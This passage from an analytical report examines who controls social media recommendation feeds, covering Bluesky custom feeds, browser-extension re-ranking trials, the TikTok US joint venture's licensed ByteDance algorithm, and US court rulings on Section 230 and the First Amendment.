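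Likes are a poor measure of use, since people can read a feed without liking it and many accounts are dormant. But by daily use, too, even the most popular outside feed reaches a small minority of people on Bluesky, although the network advertises choice of algorithm as an attraction. That feed, For You, serves tens of thousands of people a day, while Bluesky had more than a million daily users in October 2025.

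This may be partly because Bluesky keeps some powers and data for itself. The company decides which feeds new users see first, and several creators told Zhou and colleagues that newcomers do not know custom feeds exist. One said the feed directory still had the same feeds at the top as two years earlier, all in English. Discover has also used records of what people click and view, which outsiders could not see. Another creator reported that Bluesky had recently begun to share such data, and said this made "real recommendation work" possible for the first time. Bluesky's server also fetches the posts, so a post the company has removed will not appear in its app, however high an outside feed ranks it.

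The makers of feed-building tools hold some of the remaining power. Only three of the 24 feed creators interviewed had built their own systems. Most rely on services that let them define a feed by keywords, and one service, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Another service inserts a notice about itself after every 100 posts, and the feed's creator cannot remove it.

### The case against middleware

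Doubts about middleware predate Bluesky's feeds. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law at Stanford, supported the idea in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021) but thought several problems stood in its way, including cost and privacy. Bluesky provides some evidence on both.

Bluesky's feeds depend almost entirely on unpaid work. The developer of one of the most widely used tools said that donations no longer covered server costs after Bluesky grew around the US elections. The creator of one of the largest news feeds sells advertising and estimated the income at $2,000 to $3,000 over a year, about half of which went back into open-source projects. That can sustain a simple feed but would not pay for moderators or a model like X's. Advertising also gives the creator a reason to care about audience size, so even a feed free of the platform's commercial interests can be subject to its creator's.

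The privacy problem is milder on Bluesky than it would be elsewhere, because posts and likes there are public, and the For You feed needs no other data. On Facebook, many posts are meant only for friends. Someone who hired an outside firm to rank them would have to hand over what those friends had written without their consent. The firm could ask everyone's permission, but the feed would be of little use if most friends were missing from it.

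Letting people choose their feeds may also fragment the audience, since those who choose feeds that agree with them may lose sight of what everyone else is reading. A long menu of feeds may also tire them. Bluesky provides little evidence on this because so few people use its custom feeds. Fragmentation is also a weaker objection if middleware is meant to disperse power, which people can want without expecting to agree with one another.

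Feed creators exercise their own judgement. One art feed bans AI-generated images, and another promotes artists with few followers. The creator of a professional feed kept posts about Israel bombing hospitals as medically relevant, despite expecting them to offend some readers. Zhou and colleagues see the success of For You as a sign that even an open system reproduces the personalised feeds of the big platforms. This is true of the method but less true of who has control, since one person runs the feed and readers who dislike it can swipe to another without losing their friends or followers.

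### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

Outside feeds need a platform that supports them. X and Facebook have no equivalent system, so researchers have used browser extensions, small programs that can alter a web page before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested one on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the final version in 2025. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement with its policies.

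The extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of political facts. The system classed a post as polarising if it showed at least four. In one experiment the researchers moved these posts far down the feed, and in another they added more. Each experiment began with three days without changes, followed by a week of treatment, and had a control group whose feeds were not changed.

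The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after it. Seeing fewer polarising posts made these ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the feed with fewer polarising posts, but the difference had faded by the final survey. The researchers detected no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent.

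Time order on Facebook had produced no such effect over three months. This may be because it changed many things at once, including showing people more political posts and fewer uncivil ones, while the extension removed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, cutting people's exposure to them by 91%. The platforms, years and survey questions also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

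*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger trial. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X, again through a browser extension, with 9,386 people, including a control group.

| Re-ranker | What it does | Whose judgement it applies | Reduction in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
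|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and lowers insults and moral outrage | Jigsaw's classifiers | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Not significant |
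| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | A language model's guess at the views of average Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news on topics that match the user's feed | Expert ratings, used to choose 95 news sources | 0.044 |

The reduction pooled over all five was 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news. Users also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The benefit is statistically significant but very small. The experiment could not test whether it would be larger if a platform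 adopted one of these rankings for everyone. It might be, since the extension did not work on phones and writers had no reason to adapt to it.

The effect on time spent was less predictable. People used Facebook for about 22 seconds less a day and Reddit for 12 seconds less, but X for 19 seconds more. If X's own ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, outsiders who knew far less about its users should not have been able to increase it. An operator's ranking may therefore not serve its users or the operator as well as it could.

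The designers of these systems do not claim to be neutral. Stray and colleagues say that shifting people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and describe their goal as making conflict constructive without eliminating it. Many people share that goal, but someone who believes the other party deserves more anger would reject it. The classifier in the X experiment also has to recognise support for undemocratic candidates, and Americans disagree about which candidates are undemocratic. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that their treatment affected Democrats and Republicans differently, but people can still dispute its aim.

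Participants in both trials had consented to research, but the researchers randomly assigned the values used to rank their feeds, and in the first trial about three-quarters of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience. An extension that people installed because they shared its aim would give them more say, but it would also depend on new suppliers. Several of the re-rankers used a model from Google or OpenAI, and an update to that model could change which posts count as toxic or bridging even if the extension's designers changed nothing.

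### What the platform keeps

| Method | Who or what decides the order | Candidate pool | Interface | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time order | The clock, and how often people post | The user chooses accounts, and the platform removes posts that break its rules | The platform sets the default and the position of the switch | The platform can withdraw the option unless a law requires it |
| Custom feeds | The feed's creator, within the limits of the tool | Public posts that Bluesky has not removed | Bluesky decides which feeds newcomers see first | Bluesky's server has to request each list |
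| Browser extension | The extension's designers and the models they use | Posts the platform has already selected, plus any the extension adds | The platform's web page, with its posts rearranged | Desktop browsers only, and a change to the page can break it |

The main limit on extensions is that they have access only to the posts a platform sends. Piccardi's team could push down posts that X had sent, but to add polarising posts it had to take them from other participants' feeds. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge received the top 30 to 50 items. X delivers only 35 posts at a time from a few thousand candidates, so an extension that works from one delivery can rearrange about 1% of what X considered. If X ranks a party's posts low enough, they will never reach the extension.

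Custom feeds do best on the test of whether results would change if the operator's interests did, because Bluesky does not set their rules. The company could still steer newcomers towards its own Discover feed or stop requesting posts from outside feeds. Its open standard offers some protection, since another company could build an app that requests the same feeds. But in 2024 Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data, so a rival app would have depended on Bluesky for almost everything it showed.

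## TikTok in the United States: an algorithm changes operators

Custom feeds and browser extensions leave the platform's operator in place. In 2024 the US Congress went further with TikTok, a short-video app with about 170 million American users, by ordering its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the American market. Politicians feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. The sale closed in January 2026, but the company that now runs the American app uses a recommendation algorithm ByteDance developed and still owns.

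### What the 2024 law requires

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act bars app stores and hosting companies from supporting an app that a "foreign adversary" controls. Penalties can reach $5,000 for each American user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok. An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president judges to meet two conditions. First, the app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control, and owners from such a country must hold less than 20% of it. Second, the sale must rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

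Anyone with a list of shareholders can check the size of a stake. The ban on cooperation is much stricter, because a company that owns no shares could still influence a feed by supplying its software. Neither condition concerns what the feed shows, so a buyer could comply fully and still rank one American party's videos above the other's.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, citing the risk that China would use ByteDance to capture Americans' personal data. The deadline for a sale was 19 January 2025, and the law allowed one extension of up to 90 days. President Donald Trump, who took office the next day, put off enforcement five times before the sale closed.

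### Project Texas

TikTok had already tried to separate its American operations without a sale. Under Project Texas, as Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* describes it, the company stored American data with the US cloud firm Oracle and set up a unit, TikTok US Data Security (USDS), to protect it. ByteDance still owned everything. BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok’s Big Answer To US Lawmakers’ China Fears* draws on interviews with 19 current and former employees, some of whom recalled managers handing down product decisions after they had "talked to Beijing".

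Former employees also told Fortune (2024) that the barrier around the data failed in practice. USDS had its own version of Lark, the company's chat system, in an Oracle data centre, but its staff rarely used it because colleagues in the rest of the company had no access to it. They worked instead in a version that ByteDance controlled in China, and in doing so often moved American data out of the protected environment. Fortune (2024) added the next day that there was no evidence of the Chinese government using this access to spy on Americans. In July 2024 the Justice Department told a court that employees had sent sensitive data about American users through Lark (Fortune, 2024).

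If these accounts are right, USDS staff went around the barrier because they could not do their jobs without colleagues on the other side. The weak point was therefore the daily work rather than where the data was stored. This matters for the present arrangement because the new company grew out of USDS, and its chief executive and head of security both used to work there.

### The January 2026 arrangement

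Trump approved the outline of a sale in an executive order of September 2025, which the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* summarises. Two months later, lawyers were still unsure whether the American buyers would own the algorithm or only hold a long-term licence, according to *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (Keller, Chuck and Cummings, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), ByteDance licenses a copy of the algorithm to the new company and keeps the intellectual property.

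Chinese law probably contributed to this. In August 2020 China imposed export controls on algorithms used in social media, which some experts took as an attempt to influence TikTok's business abroad. When the sale closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving it.

The new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, set out the division of ownership and work in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The company's three managing investors are Silver Lake, an American investment firm; Oracle; and MGX, a firm backed by the sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates.

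| Part of the business | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX have 15% each, ByteDance 19.9% and other investors the remaining 35.1% |
| Board | Seven directors, most of them American, including Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it, and the venture retrains a licensed copy on US user data |
| User data | The venture, in Oracle's US cloud |
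| Content moderation | The venture |
| Review of source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | US companies belonging to TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns |
| Connections with TikTok in other countries | The same companies |

ByteDance therefore has a commercial interest in the American feed beyond its 19.9% stake, because its companies manage the feed's advertising. Some of the venture's other owners also have interests in ByteDance. The trading firm Susquehanna, for example, is an investor in ByteDance. One of its affiliates holds shares in the venture, and one of its managing directors sits on the venture's board.

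The licence is hard to reconcile with a ban on any cooperation over the algorithm. One could argue that ByteDance hands over a copy in a single transaction and the venture then runs it alone, but that argument would fail if ByteDance also supplied updates or helped run the system.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The fullest official defence of the venture's independence is *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The White House had asked only whether a separate law of December 2022, which bans TikTok from federal government devices, still applied. On 16 July the office concluded that it did not, because the venture "functions independently of ByteDance". In August the administration lifted its restrictions on the app, as Sunil reported in *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership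 transfer* (2026).

The 2022 law covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The Office reasoned as follows:

1. The law's mention of TikTok refers only to a version with the same ownership problem as the other banned apps, so the name alone does not bring the new version under the ban.
2. ByteDance does not provide the app, because the venture runs it from day to day.
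3. ByteDance did not develop the current app, because the venture is retraining the recommendation algorithm.
4. ByteDance does not own the venture, because "owned" means having a controlling stake.
5. The facts about the venture's safeguards confirm this reading.

The fourth step is the most convincing. The Office points out that few people would say an investor owns Meta because it holds some of the shares, and the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20%. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks the idea that "owned" no longer means "owned", and the Office concedes that the 2022 law contains no exception for divested apps. Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones than for everyone else's. Even so, a 19.9% shareholder that cannot change the board is not an owner in the everyday sense.

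But the argument about shares is incomplete, because a supplier can have power over a product without owning any of the company that sells it. The opinion never mentions the software licence, the advertising business that stayed with ByteDance, or Chew's seat on the board. The Office describes the venture as wholly controlled by American interests, although MGX, an Emirati firm, has a third of the managing investors' shares.

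The third step is the weakest. Retraining a model changes its parameters but can leave the rest of the software, which ByteDance built, unchanged. The Office nevertheless infers that, because the venture is revising the app's most important component, the whole current codebase is no longer ByteDance's. In May 2024, 20 months before the venture took over, TikTok itself argued in court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it.

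The opinion's summary says the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the letter it relies on says the venture "is retraining, testing, and updating" it. The venture's own general counsel sent that letter, dated 6 March 2026. She may have been entirely truthful, but she was speaking for a company that wanted the ban lifted. The Office cites no inspection of the system and no independent audit of the ranking. In February it had advised the White House that the app would be lawful if the facts showed that the risks were gone, and on 10 March, four days after the letter, it advised that they were gone. The Office acknowledges that different facts could cast doubt on its reading of "owned".

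It also treated the qualified divestiture as settled. Its opinion does not decide whether licensing the algorithm counts as the cooperation that the 2024 law forbids.

### Allegations of continuing ties

That question is before a federal appeals court in Washington. In March 2026 two software engineers, who own shares in the parent companies of YouTube and Instagram, asked the court to declare the deal unlawful. A former ByteDance employee then sought to join them under the name John Doe. Tan, Reid and Doe's *Procedural Motions* (2026) sets out their allegations, which include the following:

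- The venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's, as well as on its legal, privacy and human resources staff and its internal software.
- The venture's data scientists write database queries with ByteDance employees, some of them in China, and often send back the results, so ByteDance still gets aggregated data about Americans.
- The two companies approve new features together, and since January they have brought back the collection of users' precise locations.
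- The American app has the same publisher, a ByteDance subsidiary, and the same Apple identification number as the app in Russia, Iraq, Serbia and Pakistan.

The petitioners all have money at stake. Doe lost his job and believes the sale reduced the value of his ByteDance stock. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Anyone can check the allegation about the app's publisher, but a shared app is weak evidence about ranking because the same app can connect to different servers in different countries. The claim about database queries is more serious, but it depends on Doe's word. The general counsel wrote in the letter that rules forbid ByteDance's staff and systems from accessing the protected data "directly". Doe's claim does not necessarily contradict this, because an employee of the venture could have run a query and emailed the results to Beijing without giving ByteDance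 direct access.

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service does not accuse the venture of breaking the law. It does note that a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1% of Douyin Information Services, the company that owns TikTok's core technology, including the licensed algorithm. A 1% stake would not count under the Justice Department's reading of ownership, but this one comes with a board seat.

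### What retraining can change

The case for independence rests mainly on retraining. A recommender consists of several parts, however, and retraining acts directly on only one of them.

| Part | Effect of retraining on US data | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, the way the model's layers connect | None | Designing a new model |
| Features, the information the model receives | Changes how much each one counts, but not which ones exist | Rewriting the code that computes them |
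| Objective and signal weights | None | A decision by whoever sets them |
| Model parameters | Changes them, most of all where data are plentiful | Training again from random values |
| Filters and overrides | None | Editing the rules |
| Later code updates | None | Refusing, reviewing or rewriting them |

In the earlier example of posts P and Q, a reply weight of 10 put Q ahead by 0.54 to 0.30. Suppose retraining on American data raised the predicted chance of a like for P from 0.10 to 0.12. P's score would rise to 0.32, still well below Q's 0.54. The venture would have a more accurate model of Americans, but its rankings would still reflect the priorities of whoever chose the reply weight.

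Even the parameters may keep traces of their past. Engineers often begin retraining from a model's existing parameters because this is cheaper than starting from random ones. Suppose the model has one number for each topic that raises or lowers the odds of a user finishing a video. The old version assigns −2 to both cooking and protests in China, which divides the odds by about seven, whereas American data would support 0 for both. Each batch of training examples on a topic closes 1% of the remaining gap, so after n batches:

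topic number = −2 × 0.99ⁿ

Cooking appears in 500 batches, which brings its number to about −0.01. Protests in China appear in only 20, which leaves their number at −1.64, so the model still divides the odds by about five. These figures are invented and real models are far more complicated, but the same thing can happen in them. Retraining corrects a model faster on common topics than on rare ones, and the rare ones may include the subjects on which people most suspected ByteDance of interfering.

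Starting from random parameters would remove that inheritance, but the data would still reflect the old feed. If ByteDance's ranking had rarely shown videos about a subject, the records would contain few signs of interest in it, and the new model could learn to show it rarely too. The venture could counter this by showing some videos at random and learning from the reactions. Over time, records from its own feed will also replace the old ones.

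Code updates are the hardest part to assess from outside. If ByteDance handed over one copy and nothing more, the two systems will drift apart, and the venture will become more independent each year as its engineers rewrite what they received. If ByteDance keeps sending new versions, the venture will depend on it for as long as it keeps installing them. Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked which of these it was in a letter to the venture's chief executive on 29 May. He also asked:

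- whether the licence covers candidate generation, ranking, moderation or all of them;
- who designs and trains each licensed model;
- whether retraining includes the core recommendation model, and when it will finish;
- whether "user data" means people's viewing behaviour or only their profiles;
- what data flow back to ByteDance.

Markey wanted written answers by 18 June. The Justice Department's opinion came out four weeks after that date and includes no licence terms, list of retrained models or timetable.

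The venture's other safeguard is to review the source code, with Oracle's help. Markey cites a Justice Department official's 2024 estimate that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which would take three years to review. AI tools can now read code far faster, but they do not remove the official's deeper objection that a review could not establish whether a feature would serve commercial or malicious ends. For example, the code for a rule that lowers the rank of videos about protests would look the same whether the rule was meant to please advertisers or a government.

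Markey also imagines ByteDance hiding a change to the ranking inside an urgent security update. The venture would have to choose between installing the update without reviewing it and leaving users exposed while it checked. He has no evidence that this has happened. He opposed the 2024 law because he thought complying with it would force TikTok offline, and he now regards the licence as the kind of relationship the law was meant to end.

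Testing the finished system would be more informative than reading the code. An auditor with access could give ByteDance's version and the venture's version the same users and videos, then compare the two rankings topic by topic. People who retrain a downloadable chatbot such as DeepSeek's can compare the original and retrained versions this way, but outsiders have neither version of TikTok's recommender.

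### Audits before and after the transfer

Researchers can still study what the algorithm recommends. The best-known audit from before the transfer is *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues. They created hundreds of automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, trained each on videos favouring one party, and recorded about 394,000 videos that the accounts watched between April and November 2024. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, while the Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing party. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for the videos' popularity.

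*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) mentions another study in which the app's recommendations drifted towards far-right content that users had not sought out. None of this shows that ByteDance wanted a Republican slant. A model that learns from users' reactions can produce a slant without anyone intending it, as may have happened at Twitter before Elon Musk bought it.

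After the transfer, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether the app was suppressing one side in disputes over Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. They chose 67 accounts with known positions, from small creators to ones with 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos every hour. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

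Pooling all 556,946 hourly readings, as many audits do, made one side seem to get much less reach, with odds below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ that so large a gap would arise by chance. The gap disappeared when each account was given a single value. Half of the videos had contributed 99 readings or more, and each reading largely repeated the one before, so pooling treated repeated measurements of the same videos as independent evidence about the two sides. The accounts that appeared suppressed were also larger, which lowers views per follower, and those on one side of the Israel/Palestine dispute posted mostly in Arabic.

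Viewers did react differently to accounts on opposing sides. If one picked a critic and a supporter of Trump at random from the sample, the critic would have more likes, comments, shares and saves per view about 75% of the time. A pro-Palestinian account would have more of these per view than a pro-Israeli one about 82% of the time. These results confirm that 67 accounts were enough to detect a large difference.

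Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there was no moderate or large suppression on the subjects of Trump and Israel/Palestine. They found too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion. Their design could also miss a small effect, or the suppression of particular posts by an account that otherwise did well. View counts also depend on both the algorithm and the audience. If viewers reacted more strongly to critics of Trump and the feed rewarded reactions, one might expect the critics to get more reach, so equal reach could conceal a penalty. The researchers note that higher engagement does not rule out suppression.

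The two audits cannot show whether the transfer changed the political slant of the feed, because the earlier one recorded what the app recommended to controlled accounts and the later one counted how many people saw selected videos. Repeating the 2024 experiment with the same kinds of accounts would come much closer to answering the question, though the supply of political videos in an election year differs from that in other years.

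The April audit also came too late to test the complaints that followed the sale in January. Within days, users reported that they could not search for certain topics, that new videos showed no views, and that their feeds had filled with foreign clips, in one case all in Russian. TikTok blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. An outage would explain the Russian videos better than censorship would, since no American faction stood to gain from them. It could also explain the missing views and failed searches, but users could not tell whether a video showed no views because the counter had failed or because TikTok had suppressed the video.

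### New owners with interests of their own

The transfer has moved some powers from ByteDance to the venture, which now decides which videos break the rules and holds the data. Chinese law obliges ByteDance, but not the venture's managing investors, to help Chinese intelligence. If the venture trains and adjusts the ranking itself, a change in ByteDance's interests would no longer be enough to change the American feed.

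Changes to the algorithm might serve the new owners' interests. According to *Procedural Motions*, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison held a $100,000-a-head fundraiser for Trump, Susquehanna's founder gave $16 million to a pro-Trump campaign group, and MGX used the Trump family's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment. The petitioners also allege that the administration rejected a rival bid for TikTok that was $6 billion higher. On the day the sale closed, Trump wrote that TikTok would now belong to "Great American Patriots" and be "an important Voice". Ellison's son was meanwhile trying to buy the media company Warner Bros. Discovery, a purchase that required the administration's approval.

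None of this is evidence that anyone has altered the feed to benefit Trump, and the April audit found no large gap in reach between his critics and his supporters. But Congress acted against ByteDance because of what a government could make the company do, without proof that the company had done it. By that standard, owners who need favours from Washington are also a concern, and the 2024 law does not address them.

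Checks on how the new owners rank videos are also weak. Oracle helps to review the venture's code, but it also owns part of the venture and stores its data and algorithm, so it would be inspecting a system it profits from. The venture has promised audits by outside experts, but these cover its privacy and cybersecurity programme, not how it ranks videos.

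## US courts on whose speech a recommendation is

American courts have considered whether a recommendation that does harm is the operator's speech or only that of the person who made the post. Two laws protect operators, but one seems to apply only if the recommendation is the operator's speech, and the other only if it isn't.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to interfere with an operator's own expression, so an operator challenging a law on ranking argues that the feed is its own speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. When an injured person sues an operator, the operator therefore argues that the harmful material is someone else's.

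In 1995 a New York court found the online service Prodigy liable for its users' defamatory posts because it had screened and edited some offensive material, as the Appellate Division, Fourth Department recounts in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Congress wanted to overrule that decision, so in Section 230 it protected services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. The statute's text does not require operators to be neutral between viewpoints.

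### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws against what their governments saw as censorship of conservatives. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The state's lawyer explained that a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda, but could not remove just the posts that supported it. Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube sued.

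In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, which she compared to a newspaper's opinion page and a parade. Other people supply the individual messages, she wrote, but "the larger offering is the platform's". In her view, it made no difference that the platforms carry almost everything users submit, or that nobody would mistake a single post for the company's own view. Texas wanted to correct a mix of views it considered skewed, but Kagan wrote that a state may not alter a private speaker's choices for that purpose.

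This reasoning covers feeds that apply the operator's own content standards, such as a rule against hate speech. In a footnote, the Court declines to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". McBrien (2024) concludes in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that platforms will have a substantial burden to show that other kinds of curation are expressive.

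Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, explained why the difference might matter. In her view, if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also questioned whether any human being has chosen to reject a particular view if owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito similarly asked whether decisions that an AI's own programmers cannot explain are as expressive as an editor's.

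This distinction would be hard to apply to X's feed. If a model had replaced every human judgement, as xAI's README nearly claims, X would have a weaker argument that the feed is its own expression. But X also applies content filters, the kind of standard Kagan described. The weight on replies is harder to classify, because it treats all viewpoints alike on its face but is still a human choice.

Barrett also questioned whether foreign ownership could weaken a platform's claim to protection, since foreign corporations located abroad have no First Amendment rights. TikTok's American feed may therefore have a stronger claim under its new operator than it had under ByteDance.

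In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to block California's SB 976, which requires a parent's consent before a child can use an "addictive feed". The law defines that term broadly enough to cover most personalised recommendations. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects an operator's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. These decisions are hard to separate in a ranked feed, where raising one post lowers another.

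### The "neutral tools" cases

Operators have won most Section 230 cases about recommendations. Many courts protect a defendant if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. A service fails the third condition if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Giving users "neutral tools", which they can use for good or bad purposes, does not count as a material contribution.

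| Case | What the service did | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Roommates.com (Ninth Circuit, 2008) | Made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and also offered an open comment box | No protection for the compulsory questions, but protection for the box |
| Force v. Facebook (Second Circuit, 2019) | Matched users with content, allegedly including material from Hamas | Protection |
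| Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Recommended discussion groups, including one through which a user bought the drugs that killed him | Protection |
| Gonzalez v. Google (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Recommended Islamic State videos on YouTube | Protection, but the Supreme Court later set the judgment aside without ruling on Section 230 |
| Doe v. Grindr (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Matched a minor with nearby adults on a dating app | Protection |
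| M.P. v. Meta (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Allegedly directed white supremacist posts to the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston | Protection |

MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting* (2025) quotes the judges as writing that "acts of arranging and sorting content are integral to the function of publishing".

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (28 April 2026) shows what the judges mean by "neutral". Members of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar sought at least $150 billion from Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts that incited violence against them. The court imagined a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story provokes more comments and angry reactions, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns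 to post more stories like it. The court still held that Section 230 barred the claims, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts.

This neutrality resembles aim-relative neutrality, with engagement as the aim. It is far from neutrality of outcome, since the conspiracy story reaches many more people than the recipe. A feed can therefore count as "neutral" under the doctrine and still treat the people it affects unevenly.

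Some design claims do survive. Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawsuit alleging that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The alleged harm came from using the filter and did not depend on anything another user had posted.

### Anderson v. TikTok

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, took a different course in August 2024. TikTok's For You page had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video, which urged viewers to film themselves choking, to Nylah Anderson, who was ten. She tried the challenge and died. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under Section 230. The appeals court revived it as follows:

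1. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided.
2. According to *Moody*, a platform engages in its own expression when its algorithm compiles other people's posts.
3. The recommendation to Nylah was therefore TikTok's own speech.
4. Section 230 does not bar a claim about that speech.

The court did not find TikTok liable, and it suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

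Critics have focused on the move from the second step to the third. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* points out that *Moody* considered only whether states could compel platforms to carry content. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, notes that the challenge is older than TikTok and thinks the law should not hold the wrong party liable. New York's Appellate Division objected that if ranking a post makes it the platform's own speech, every service that ranks posts could be liable for every defamatory post it shows, which is the result Congress passed Section 230 to prevent.

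McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, rejects the Third Circuit's argument but accepts the result. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately in the case, relied on an older distinction between publishers and distributors. Traditionally, a newspaper was liable for a defamatory article much as its writer was, but a bookseller was liable only if it knew or should have known what a book contained. In his view, Section 230 removed publisher liability and left distributor liability in place.

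The judges who ruled for Meta in the Rohingya case were unhappy with the law they applied. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have followed *Anderson* because, in her view, a recommendation carries a message distinct from the post's. Judge Ryan Nelson would deny protection to personalised algorithms, but he thought Facebook's 2009 algorithm, as alleged, was too primitive for a test case. Earlier decisions bound all three judges, and only a larger panel of their court or the Supreme Court can overturn those decisions.

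### The Buffalo rulings

After a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, survivors and relatives sued social media companies, alleging that the companies had addicted and radicalised him. New York's Appellate Division dismissed their claims in July 2025. It described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because Section 230 barred the claims if the recommendations were other people's content, and the First Amendment barred them if the recommendations were the companies' own speech.

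The second half of that argument is doubtful. The judges reasoned that the question left open in *Moody* did not apply because the companies had chosen material to maximise the gunman's engagement, so their algorithms did not respond "solely" to his behaviour. But maximising engagement is the usual reason for giving people what their behaviour suggests they want, and it is not obviously a content standard of the kind Kagan had in mind.

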